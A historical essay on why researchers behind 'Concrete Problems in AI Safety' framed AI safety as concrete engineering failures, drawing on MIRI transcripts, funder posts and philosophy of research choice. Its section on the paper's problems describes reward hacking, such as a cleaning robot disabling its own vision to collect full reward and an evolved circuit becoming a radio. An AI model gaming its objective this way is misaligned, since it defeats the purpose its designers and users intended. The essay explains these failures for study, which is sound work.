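# Why early AI safety researchers chose concrete failures of existing systems: the reasons given, 2015 to 2017

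## The papers, the authors and the problems they chose

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. In the early 2010s, much of the public discussion was about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Between about 2015 and 2017, a small group of machine learning researchers, backed by a few funders, recast the subject as a set of engineering problems that they could study on the systems of the time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released that June, is the best-known statement of this approach.

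Researchers had several reasons to choose concrete failures. Others in the field would recognise the problems as their own, reviewers could judge the results, and experiments could begin at once. The work also did not depend on anyone's opinion of superintelligence, which many in the field regarded as speculation. Some of these reasons concern how others would receive the work and others concern how research succeeds, and it is not obvious which mattered most.

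### Machine learning and objective functions

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer has written. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies data and a training procedure, which adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the program does well at the task. By 2016 the most successful systems were deep neural networks, which pass information through many layers of simple units and have far too many parameters for anyone to set by hand.

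The objective function is the formal measure of "doing well" that training maximises. Dario Amodei, the first author of the 2016 paper, gave examples in an interview that Conn (2016) released as *Transcript: Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*. For a speech recogniser, the measure is the share of words it gets right or wrong. For an image classifier, it is the fraction of images classified correctly, and for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, it is the probability of winning. Anything the designer leaves out of the measure has no influence on training, even if the designer cares about it.

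Reinforcement learning applies the same idea to systems that act. The system, called the agent, takes an action, its environment changes, and it receives a number called the reward. Nobody tells it the right move in each situation, but over many attempts, training makes actions that lead to a high total reward more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the score. To find better actions, the agent has to try some whose results it cannot yet predict. Amodei and colleagues thought the growing promise of reinforcement learning made safety more pressing. A speech recogniser only outputs text, whereas a system that runs an industrial process can do damage that people may be unable to correct.

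### How people discussed AI safety around 2014

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, made the most detailed case for worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, summarised his argument in an August 2015 review of the field, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom argued that once machines match humans, far more capable machines could follow quickly, and one of them might gain enough power to pursue a badly chosen goal at humanity's expense. In his example, an AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then large parts of the universe into paperclips. The harm comes from the AI pursuing a badly specified goal exactly, not from misunderstanding it.

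The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, worked on the same worry, with more mathematics, formal logic and philosophy than most machine learning researchers used. These were tiny organisations. Open Philanthropy put MIRI's revenue for 2014 at $1,237,557 and FHI's budget for 2013 at about £700,000. (By May 2026 the subject was large enough for Singapore to hold a second international meeting on its research priorities, which led to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).)

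Few machine learning researchers took part. Open Philanthropy judged in 2015 that the problem received very little attention from dedicated researchers, and very little of that from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, said in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase that the AI researchers he had tried to persuade had usually never studied the issue. One exception was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, who had expressed concerns close to Bostrom's.

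In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run organisation in Boston led by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, held a conference on the future of AI. Many machine learning researchers then signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, set out a research agenda to accompany the letter. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for grants, and about 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million.

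Those numbers show that money would attract researchers. They are weaker evidence that researchers accepted Bostrom's argument, since the call for proposals also covered law, economics and autonomous weapons. Open Philanthropy was unsure how many of the letter's signatories thought loss of control over advanced AI was a problem worth researching. Still, some AI researchers were now discussing AI risk. Jacob Steinhardt, a PhD student at Stanford, named Russell, Eric Horvitz and Tom Dietterich among them in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), an essay he wrote for other researchers. A year later, he co-wrote "Concrete Problems" with five others.

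### Accidents, and where the design goes wrong

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of real AI systems. The designer has a task in mind, perhaps never specified exactly, and the finished system does something harmful and unexpected. The definition excludes malicious acts, such as a criminal exploiting a security flaw to trick a face recognition system. The authors also set aside privacy, fairness and economic effects, though they support research on all three. Because the definition sets no minimum level of capability, it covers both a faulty speech recogniser and Bostrom's paperclip factory, but the authors say that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios.

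"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents into three categories by where the design process went wrong. In the first, the objective function is wrong, so the system would do harm even if it learned perfectly from unlimited data. In the second, the designer knows the right objective, or could consult a person who does, but consulting takes too much time or money to do often. In the third, the objective is right, but the system learns badly because it has too little training data, the data are poor, or the model is too simple for the situation. The paper places five research problems in these categories and illustrates each with a fictional robot that cleans offices.

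Two of the five problems come from a wrong objective function. *Side effects* are harm to parts of the environment that the objective function leaves out. If the objective function counts only cleaning, the robot will knock over a vase when that lets it clean faster. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything else in an office that the robot could damage.

To discourage unwanted changes, the designer could subtract from the reward a penalty d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the office's present state sᵢ and its starting state s₀. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" points out that an agent with this penalty would resist every change, including changes that other people make. A better baseline is the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing. But doing nothing is hard to define, since an agent that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box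 is not harmless. The penalty also depends on how the designer measures distance, because a spinning fan counts as a constant environment on some measures and a constantly changing one on others.

*Reward hacking* is scoring well on the objective function in a way that defeats its purpose. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess in the office, it can earn the full reward by disabling its own vision, because the reward depends on what its sensors report rather than on whether the office is clean. Amodei and colleagues also cite a real case, in which researchers used a genetic algorithm (a search method modelled on evolution) to design a circuit that would keep time. The algorithm produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

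The authors argue that these cases share causes, in response to the possible objection that each is one designer's mistake and calls for more care rather than a research programme. An agent can often observe only part of the outcome its designer wants. A measure may also track a goal well until a system optimises the measure hard, and then stop tracking it, which economists know as Goodhart's law. If the errors do have shared causes, the same remedies may work for many of them.

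*Scalable oversight* is the problem of training an agent on an objective that takes too much effort to check every time. The cleaning robot should throw out stray candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones. It could get every decision right by asking the people in the office about every object, but that would take too much of their time, so it has to learn from a few answers which objects people would want back. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* offers a formal version, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. The agent therefore has to find easily observed signals that predict the reward, and learn when those signals stop being reliable.

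The last two problems concern learning. *Safe exploration* is the problem of how an agent can try new things without causing a disaster. The robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers often add a fixed rule, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works when the dangers are few and the designers know them all beforehand. The authors doubt it would work for an agent running a power grid.

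*Distributional shift* is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. Cleaning strategies that the robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. Performance can drop sharply even when the change looks small. Steinhardt's essay cites a program for picking out names in text whose accuracy fell from 92% on one dataset to 58% on a superficially similar one. Amodei and colleagues worry most about silent failure, where the system performs badly but is still confident. They want systems that often perform well on new data and can detect when they don't.

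The limits of a standard method show why this problem remains open. Let x be an input, y the correct output, p₀ the distribution of the training data and p₁ the distribution in use. The method assumes that inputs may change but the relation between input and output does not, so p₀(y|x) = p₁(y|x). One can then estimate how well the system will perform by giving each training example the weight p₁(x)/p₀(x), so that examples resembling the new data count for more. When the two distributions are far apart, a few examples get enormous weights and the estimate becomes useless. The assumption is also untestable in practice, because little or no labelled data exists for the new setting, and if it is false, the method may fail without warning.

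Some of the problems on this list had been studied before. Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five, and they describe their treatment of side effects and reward hacking as more exploratory because less earlier work existed. Some of that earlier work came from groups that also wrote about superintelligence. Stuart Armstrong, whom the paper cites in connection with FHI, had discussed "low impact" agents in 2012. Reward hacking generalises "wireheading", an older problem in which an agent tampers with the source of its own reward, and MIRI was among those who had studied it. Amodei and colleagues credit both institutes in their review of related efforts. They describe MIRI's work as more philosophical and their own focus as the empirical study of practical problems in modern machine learning. They therefore departed from the older discussion partly in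 the problems they chose and partly in how they described and proposed to study them.

### The six authors and their ties

Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Amodei and Olah were joint first authors and contributed equally. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley. Christiano did a minority of his work on the paper as a contractor, some of it at OpenAI. By the August 2016 interview, Amodei had moved to OpenAI.

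Amodei and Steinhardt knew each other by October 2013, when both were at Stanford, Amodei as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and Steinhardt as a graduate student in computer science. That month they had a long meeting with MIRI about its strategy, together with Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who later wrote Open Philanthropy's posts on AI. According to the transcript that MIRI (2014) released, Karnofsky opened the meeting by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told one another how bad they thought MIRI's strategy was. By 2015 Amodei and Steinhardt were scientific advisors to Open Philanthropy, and Muehlhauser, who had represented MIRI at the meeting, was a research analyst there. Steinhardt thanked Christiano, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser for comments on drafts of his essay that year, and "Concrete Problems" acknowledges informal writing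 by two of its authors as an inspiration.

Karnofsky recommended the paper when it came out, in a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Karnofsky 2016). He disclosed that four of the authors were "friends and technical advisors" of the Open Philanthropy Project, but did not name them in that passage. Open Philanthropy's 2015 review had already listed research areas recommended by two of the authors, Amodei and Steinhardt, including systems that judge their own reliability accurately and systems that cope with changes of context. Both areas reappear in the paper under distributional shift. Because Amodei and Steinhardt had helped form the funder's view, its enthusiasm in 2016 was not an independent judgment of the agenda.

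The work also had other financial and institutional support. Christiano had a grant from FLI, and the authors thank the Google Brain team for a supportive environment and for encouraging them to publish. Such thanks are customary, but Google also promoted the paper on its research blog, in Olah's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016). OpenAI had promoted it a day earlier in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), signed by Christiano and Greg Brockman. Both employers were willing to be publicly associated with the work, whatever reluctance the authors expected from the wider field.

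### The sources in order of date

The evidence for the authors' reasons ranges from private strategy talks to corporate blog posts. The talks are valuable because they came before the paper and were meant for a smaller audience. But MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcripts for clarity, brevity and privacy, so they are better evidence of people's positions than of their exact words.

- **27 October 2013, edited transcript.** Amodei, Steinhardt and Karnofsky meet Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI. MIRI (2014) published the 62-page text the following January, with a summary of disagreements that all five participants approved.
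- **21 January 2014, edited transcript.** Steinhardt and Muehlhauser talk about MIRI's strategy and its communication with researchers. MIRI (2014) released six pages in February.
- **23 January 2015, research agenda.** The date is that of the last update to the priorities document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark.
- **2015, essay.** Steinhardt addresses other AI researchers on short-term and long-term risks.
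- **August 2015, funder's review and interview notes.** Open Philanthropy's review also appeared on GiveWell's site, as GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). The notes are the funder's own account of a talk between Steinhardt and Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015).
- **May 2016, funder's blog posts.** Karnofsky defines his terms on 6 May in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He makes the case for funding in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*.
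- **21 and 22 June 2016, paper and blog posts.** "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appears, with the posts by OpenAI, Olah and Karnofsky.
- **2016, research agenda.** MIRI sets out its own problems for machine learning systems in Taylor et al. (2016).
- **30 and 31 August 2016, interview.** FLI releases the recording as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016), and Conn's transcript follows a day later. The transcript's punctuation attaches Christiano to Stanford and Steinhardt to OpenAI; the paper's title page has the correct affiliations.
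- **6 September 2016, funder's blog post.** Karnofsky describes how his opinions changed in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2016).
- **2017, blog post on a survey.** The blog Slate Star Codex discusses what AI researchers told a survey about the value of safety work.

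## How to tell a strategic reason from a belief about method

Suppose a researcher in 2016 studies reward hacking in a video game because she expects reviewers to understand the paper. Her reason is strategic, because it depends on how an audience of researchers, reviewers, funders or the press will respond. If she instead chose the game because she can run an experiment in it and find out within days whether her idea is wrong, her reason is methodological. It would hold even if nobody read the result, because it rests on a belief about how research makes progress.

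Both kinds of reason are common in science. In *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming gave a methodological reason why, as far as he knew, nobody at Bell Telephone Laboratories had worked on time travel or antigravity in his 30 years there. They had "no attack on the problem", meaning no reasonable idea of how to begin. Strategic reasons get less discussion. *How to choose a good scientific problem*, a 2009 essay in the journal Molecular Cell, says that scientists rarely talk explicitly about problem choice, and that this can lead them to pick problems whose results will get into valued journals and earn them a job and tenure. *Research topic choice* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) reviews theories from economics and sociology that treat topic choice as part of a scientist's competitive strategy.

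Strategic reasons can be unselfish. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer propose a general formula in which a line of research is rational for a person or group exactly when it serves a given set of goals. The goals may be purely epistemic, such as explaining a phenomenon, or they may include practical ones. A researcher who wants her colleagues' approval to get promoted has a strategic reason with a personal goal. If she wants their approval because it will bring fifty more people to the problem, her reason is still strategic, since it fails if her colleagues aren't persuaded, but her goal is epistemic.

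Some reasons could be of either kind. If reviewers can judge the results, the work is easier to publish. They will also catch more mistakes, which is part of how research makes progress.

### Choosing a problem and describing it

Problem selection means choosing what to work on, and framing means choosing how to describe the work and its purpose. A researcher can select a problem for methodological reasons and then frame it for an audience.

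In the January 2014 conversation that MIRI published, Steinhardt gave advice on both how to present AI safety and what to work on. He said he would motivate AI safety by pointing to bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems and to people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser had already drafted a text along those lines, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", and thought most researchers would find it more compelling than an argument about self-improving superintelligence. Steinhardt wanted people to work on turning intuitively desirable properties of a system into formal specifications. He also held a belief about method, that it is better to approach a very hard problem through a series of easier ones.

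Researchers' reasons for framing a problem a certain way are weak evidence of why they chose it. Even if Amodei and colleagues used an office-cleaning robot as their example because it would not alarm readers, they may have chosen side effects and reward hacking for another reason.

Still, a framing that one person adopts strategically, for its appeal, can change which problems other people select. Muehlhauser said that some people disliked the "trustworthy programs" framing because they expected it to draw researchers into work of barely any value. He had also learned from MIRI's workshops that people who treated its questions as interesting puzzles could work all day on something very close to MIRI's concerns without producing anything useful for those concerns.

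Scholars who use unconventional methods may choose a risky method first and then work on how others will receive it. Koppman and Leahey (2019), in *Who moves to the methodological edge*, interviewed 25 scholars who had used such methods or were well placed to use them. The most common successful ways of managing the career risk involved demonstrating competence in conventional methods.

### Strategy without concealment

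People can state a strategic reason openly, as Karnofsky did in 2016 when he argued in public that concrete problems would help a field to grow. Adapting a description to an audience also doesn't make it false. Gieryn (1983) argued this in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, using the case of John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted more public support for science. When Tyndall compared science with religion, he called it practically useful and stressed that it tested its theories against observed facts, but when he compared it with engineering, he called it theoretical, and valuable as culture even without any application. He had a motive for changing his description, because usefulness alone would not win government grants. Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that industrialists could pay for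 research out of the profits it brought them.

Boundary-work is Gieryn's term for setting science apart from something else by attributing selected characteristics to it. Tyndall described science as practical or theoretical depending on his interests, but Gieryn judged him "not disingenuous" because science really is both. This defence works only when both descriptions are true, and it applies to how people describe their work, not why they chose it.

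Gieryn also expected to find boundary-work between specialties within a science. Amodei and colleagues fit this pattern when they call MIRI's work more philosophical and their own more empirical. The contrast was broadly accurate, and it would also have helped machine learning researchers see the paper as part of their field. It was mild boundary-work, because Amodei and colleagues credited MIRI with earlier work on the same problems, whereas the Edinburgh anatomists in another of Gieryn's cases shut phrenologists out of science altogether.

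Private doubt does not prove insincerity either. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory (treating it as if it were true) from pursuing it (working on it). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* gives his rule for choosing among research traditions (broad families of theories and methods), which is to accept the one that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is solving them fastest. One objection is that there is no agreed way to count problems, since the motion of the planets could be one problem or eight.

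*Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) describes pursuit as exploration, in which a scientist can make an idea precise, apply it to new cases and test it without believing that it is true. On this account, pursuit is justified if the expected gain in knowledge is worth the resources it takes. A researcher in 2016 could therefore doubt that failures of existing systems were the same in kind as those of far more capable ones, and still have a good methodological reason to study existing systems, because the experiments took few resources and might reduce the doubt. A researcher who was sure that the experiments would teach her nothing would have no such reason.

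### Five tests and their weaknesses

The most direct test is whether the person would make the same choice if there were no audience to win over. Šešelja and colleagues describe a similar exercise for projects that funders currently disfavour, such as the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which involves setting the funding trend aside and judging whether the project is still promising. Nobody can observe the situation without an audience, so the person or a historian has to imagine what the choice would be. The situation is also hard to specify, because an audience supplies collaborators, criticism and money, and most methods work worse without them.

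Historians can more easily check whether a person gives the same reason in private and in public. Someone who tells reviewers that a problem is important but tells friends that it is merely a way to get published has revealed a strategic reason. But matching reasons prove little, because a person can give a strategic reason in both places, and differing reasons may reflect only framing, as with Tyndall. People can also tailor their arguments to the listener in private. In January 2014, Steinhardt was trying to change MIRI's approach, so he had an incentive to choose arguments that would persuade Muehlhauser.

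A reason is less likely to be an excuse for taking a reward if the person held it before the reward was available. Steinhardt was urging MIRI to offer researchers a well-identified "next core difficulty" a year before the Future of Life Institute had $10 million to give away. But it is hard to date when the rewards began. Steinhardt worked in computer science, where, as he told Muehlhauser, people "tend to work on what they can evaluate". Such a field can reward a preference for well-defined problems for so long that its members come to hold it sincerely.

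A choice that meant giving up something, such as publications or colleagues' respect, also seems more likely to rest on belief. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) gives a reason for caution. It used about 6.5 million abstracts, mostly from biomedicine, to compare papers that repeated known relationships between chemicals with papers that reported new ones. Papers that only repeated known relationships received 8.38 citations on average, and those that reported a new relationship between known chemicals received 11.00. For a scientist who cares only about citations, looking for a new relationship is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 76% (8.38/11.00) of the chance for a safer project that repeats a known one. Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that the riskier projects succeed that often. If they are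 right, scientists who choose those projects lose citations on average.

Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists most plausibly take the risk as an occasional gamble for extraordinary recognition. They found that winners of 137 different prizes had used risky strategies more often than other scientists. Their explanation is an inference about motive, and failed projects left no papers to count. If that explanation is right, though, people sometimes make a real sacrifice for a strategic reason. Where career and method favour the same problem, the choice requires no sacrifice, so the test cannot distinguish a strategic reason from a belief about method.

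The remaining test is whether researchers' later conduct fits the reason, but the result is hard to interpret. Someone who took up concrete problems only to win an audience might drop them after winning it. People also drop problems because they have solved them or changed their minds, and keep working on problems because they have built careers on them. Researchers' later accounts of their reasons have a further drawback, because by then they knew how the choice had turned out.

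### Three invented researchers

Three hypothetical researchers all work on reward hacking in 2016. Vera privately thinks the work is useless in itself, but she does it to gain standing with machine learning researchers, whom she hopes to interest in superintelligence later. Martin believes that small experiments are the only way to learn anything about AI safety, and he would do them even if nobody else ever saw the results. Priya agrees with Martin about experiments and also wants more researchers to join the field, and either reason alone would have been enough for her.

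| Test | Vera | Martin | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice with no audience? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same reason in private and public? | No, unless she admits her plan | Yes | Perhaps not: she may stress experiments to reviewers and growth to funders |
| Held before it paid? | Probably not | Yes | Yes, at least for her belief in experiments |
| Willing to bear a cost? | Yes, if she expects influence later | Yes | Yes, while either reason holds |
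| Later conduct? | Leaves once she has her audience | Stays even if the audience leaves | Stays while either reason holds |

Vera is easy to identify if a record of her private opinion survives. If she is discreet and patient, no test available to an outsider in 2016 will distinguish her from Martin.

Priya is a harder case because the no-audience test gives the same result for her as for Martin. It correctly shows that her belief in experiments was sufficient, but it misses her strategic reason entirely. To find that, one has to reverse the test and suppose that she lost her faith in small experiments but still had an audience to win. Martin would then choose another problem, while Priya would not. (Someone who needed both reasons together would change problems in either case.)

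Philosophers call this overdetermination. If two lamps light a room and either is bright enough to read by, the question of which one makes reading possible has no answer. Asking Priya for "the" reason has the same problem. She will probably name whichever reason suits the person asking, and her answer will be true but incomplete. It is better to ask whether she held each reason and whether each would have been enough on its own.

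Cases like Priya's were probably common in machine learning, because a problem with a clear experiment appeals both to researchers who want to make progress and to reviewers who want to see it. A paper with six authors is harder to interpret, since it gives one set of reasons even though one author may resemble Martin and another Priya. Duerr and Fischer advise care with historical claims about who had which reasons, especially claims about groups. Whether the agenda was good for the field is a separate question, since, as Šešelja and colleagues point out, a line of research can serve a scientific community whatever the individual researchers' motives.

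### What edited transcripts and self-reports can establish

MIRI's transcripts show that Steinhardt was recommending both a change of framing and an approach through easier problems more than two years before "Concrete Problems" appeared, so he did not invent either idea afterwards to justify the paper. But a paraphrased expression such as "shift in framing" is too weak a basis for an argument.

Arguing from what a transcript leaves out is even riskier. Steinhardt drafted the summary of the October 2013 meeting, and Yudkowsky rewrote the statements of his own views. According to MIRI, a couple of points were then cut because the participants could not easily agree on the phrasing. MIRI also released a full transcript, but it does not cover the earlier talks among Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt, which may have been franker than a meeting with the people they were criticising.

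Self-reports raise a different problem, because an honest person and someone protecting an organization's image would both deny a strategic motive. In a heavily edited email exchange, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) discussed the accusation that GiveWell was evasive about the value of the far future. Karnofsky agreed that it had been somewhat tight-lipped. Speaking for himself, he said that this was not "for PR purposes" and that he had found it hard to convey his views in his questioners' language. Only evidence from elsewhere could show whether he was right about himself.

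Even people inside the field could not always tell what motivated their contemporaries. In January 2014, Muehlhauser told Steinhardt that some AI scientists thought transformative AI was feasible within 50 years and wrote as if making it safe would be fairly straightforward. Muehlhauser could not tell whether they expected this or wrote it because it was best for their funding and status. Steinhardt was unsure too. He said they might be underestimating the difficulty, might not be used to thinking about how things could go wrong, or might not want to think that their own work could have bad consequences. Asking a scientist would not reveal that last motive, because he would sincerely deny having it.

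## Legibility to machine learning researchers

A problem is legible to researchers to the extent that they recognise it as part of their field. MIRI's problems were not very legible to machine learning researchers in January 2014, when Steinhardt and Muehlhauser met. Both wanted more AI researchers to work on safety, but they disagreed about why so few did.

### The January 2014 conversation

Muehlhauser blamed inferential distance, the number of steps of argument between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion. In MIRI's paraphrase, he described researchers who told him that human-level AI was 300 years away but had read nothing on the question. When he suggested measuring progress per hour of skilled research instead of per calendar year, they said they had never thought about it. Others told him that nobody could put a probability on such things. He answered that they were already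 relying on a forecast, since they paid into retirement accounts on the assumption that AI would not overturn the economy within 15 years. They agreed but still declined to estimate, because nothing he described would affect them in the next five years and they didn't want to spend time on it.

Steinhardt thought that "cultural distance" and poor communication might be the bigger obstacles. He defended the researchers, arguing that even the best forecasters had been bad at predicting distant developments, so in practice it worked better to find the next challenge and work on it. Muehlhauser objected that someone who expected AI in more than 150 years should perhaps leave AI safety for biosecurity. Steinhardt conceded that a rough estimate of when AI would arrive should influence which field, or even subfield, a person enters, but he did not think it should much affect which problem they work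 on within it.

If Muehlhauser was right, recruiting a researcher means persuading her to accept a forecast before she can see why the work is worth doing, whereas if Steinhardt was right, it is enough to show her a good next problem.

Steinhardt also had explanations less flattering to MIRI. Some academics had engaged with its ideas and concluded that decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice and one of MIRI's main subjects, had nothing to do with AI safety. He suspected they were right. Others might find the problem important but immature, and academics typically respond to such problems by waiting, building tools or working on a related problem. He found much of Yudkowsky's writing unclear, and better at evangelising for a view than at informing sceptical readers. He thought Muehlhauser's plainer style would work better with academics.

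Steinhardt and Muehlhauser ran into this difficulty in their own exchange. Steinhardt doubted that anyone needed to prove AI systems safe. Muehlhauser asked whether he doubted even the weaker claim that proving some properties of a system's core would give a better guarantee than testing alone. Steinhardt replied that this argument required a listener who already agreed with MIRI about AI with planet-wide consequences. But Muehlhauser had only meant the standard case for formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Steinhardt knew MIRI well, yet he mistook an ordinary engineering argument for a claim about superintelligence, probably because MIRI's director was making it. If so, a new description would not have been enough on its own, because it also mattered who gave it.

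### "Trustworthy autonomous programs"

Steinhardt's proposal to motivate safety research by pointing to unacceptable software errors matched Muehlhauser's existing draft, "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Muehlhauser imagined MIRI as one of many groups working on the safety of future autonomous systems. MIRI would explain the problem the same way the other groups did, then name the research it found most promising and acknowledge that other researchers preferred different approaches.

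He had published in a similar style before. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, which he wrote for MIRI in August 2013, starts from the view, common among safety engineers, that a neural network's high accuracy on the available data does not prove that it will perform well on all possible inputs. His examples of verified software include flight control, rail control and pacemakers, and he mentions human-level AI only in passing. He thanked Steinhardt, Christiano and Yudkowsky for feedback, almost three years before Steinhardt and Christiano published "Concrete Problems" with four co-authors.

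Steinhardt added that the engineering case was sufficient. He disagreed with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and which was among the first things he had seen on MIRI's website. He also did not share all of MIRI's views about self-improving AI, but he still thought the safety problem was very important. In his view, a researcher did not have to be confident of disaster, and it was reasonable to think either that things would probably be fine or that they probably would not.

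When Muehlhauser asked Steinhardt which problems he would steer people towards, Steinhardt's first choice was the formal specification of desirable properties. Researchers in program analysis could already prove that a program met a specification, and Steinhardt expected them to welcome progress on writing better ones. Few of them tried this themselves, because they knew it was very hard and saw no good approach. Steinhardt also suggested verification methods that combine logical and probabilistic guarantees, work on values, and better tools for interpreting what a system has learned.

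This list differs considerably from the five problems of 2016. It suits people who prove theorems about programs, whereas "Concrete Problems" addresses people who train systems on data. Formal specification and the wrong objective function are the closest match, since both involve a designer failing to write down what she wants. The description of the danger changed less than the list, as Amodei and colleagues still attributed accidents to poor design.

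### The 2013 dispute about academics

In October 2013, three months before that conversation, five people argued about whether academics could help at all. In MIRI's edited transcript of the meeting, Karnofsky says that the problem is too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he trains himself, and that it has to become a field like string theory, with a large and decentralised community. Yudkowsky replies that he would be keener on this if he could picture how everyone would learn to build a safe AI without anyone having learned to build an unsafe one five years earlier.

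Yudkowsky also doubted that academics would do the work well. He said people who proposed designs for safe AI did not attack their own proposals the way computer security experts routinely do. Karnofsky thought this happens when nobody takes a subject seriously. He thought academics lacked only cause neutrality, the willingness to choose a problem for its importance, and would be as self-critical as usual if they came to AI safety for some other reason. Amodei found Yudkowsky's argument circular because all its examples of the missing skill came from a subject whose value was in dispute. Steinhardt added that MIRI should not judge newcomers by the proposals they made in their first 100 hours, which he considered as unfair as judging Yudkowsky by how well he could implement a machine learning algorithm.

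In his reply, Karnofsky assumes that people can do useful safety work without having chosen it for its importance, and the later agenda depended on that assumption.

Late in the meeting, Muehlhauser said the dispute confused him, since engaging academics was a large part of his job. Steinhardt and Amodei answered that the dispute was over which academics to engage, and how. MIRI had mostly approached mathematicians, partly for legibility. MIRI (2013) had observed in its strategy for that year that mathematical research gets academic "traction" more easily than strategic research.

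MIRI chose to work on the Löbian obstacle partly for its legibility. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so an agent that acts only on proofs has trouble approving a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Yudkowsky explained that he valued the problem because it was crisp enough for other people to work on. He was not sure that it stood in the way of building AI at all. Steinhardt, a critic of MIRI, had heard him say so several times but had misunderstood him each time, thinking he meant that it was a minor obstacle which still had to be overcome.

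Karnofsky then proposed the more direct approach of convincing people in Steinhardt's field that the danger was real and that they should be careful and work on it. According to MIRI's summary of the meeting, he and Amodei thought it relatively easy to rally people behind safety issues, while Yudkowsky thought it hard. Amodei pointed out that NASA took asteroids seriously, and he believed that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky recalled that the physicist Leo Szilard had needed a letter from Einstein to bring the nuclear chain reaction to President Roosevelt's attention, and he doubted that such a letter would work today. He ranked dangers from easiest to hardest for people to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought government understanding stopped somewhere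 between viruses and nanotechnology. He also said that Foresight, a nanotechnology organisation, had tried and failed to engage academics. Amodei thought Foresight's technical ideas were poor, which would explain the failure without assuming that academics were generally reluctant to engage.

Neither Amodei nor Yudkowsky had evidence on the most important point, whether researchers change their topic when someone warns them. Amodei's examples concern governments and agencies that decide what to monitor or fund, and Yudkowsky's ranking of AI as the hardest danger to explain is an impression. But if his ranking was right, that is a reason to describe AI danger as something easier to explain, as Steinhardt's advice in January did.

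The five also disagreed about how to present problems to academics. Amodei thought it was enough to explain in plain English the problem and why people should care, because academics were smart enough to do the rest. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve much of a problem himself before he could hand it over. In the summary, Steinhardt agrees with Amodei, but in the transcript he also expects Yudkowsky's method to attract more engagement, because academics can easily get a paper out of a problem that is already 80% solved.

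MIRI's experience gave some support to both sides. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser wrote that top researchers complained most often that the work was not formal enough, or was so unclear that following it took more effort than they would spend. "Concrete Problems" was closer to Amodei's method. It described its problems mainly in prose, used a cleaning robot as an illustration, and left much of the formal work to readers.

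### The argument in premises

Neither conversation contains the whole case for legibility in one place, but its parts fit together as follows:

1. Machine learning researchers will not study unfamiliar arguments about the far future.
2. They do recognise failures of engineered systems as problems for people like them.
3. A description of AI safety in terms of such failures keeps enough of the original problem for their work to help with it.

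If all three are true, anyone who wants these researchers to contribute should describe AI safety as an engineering problem.

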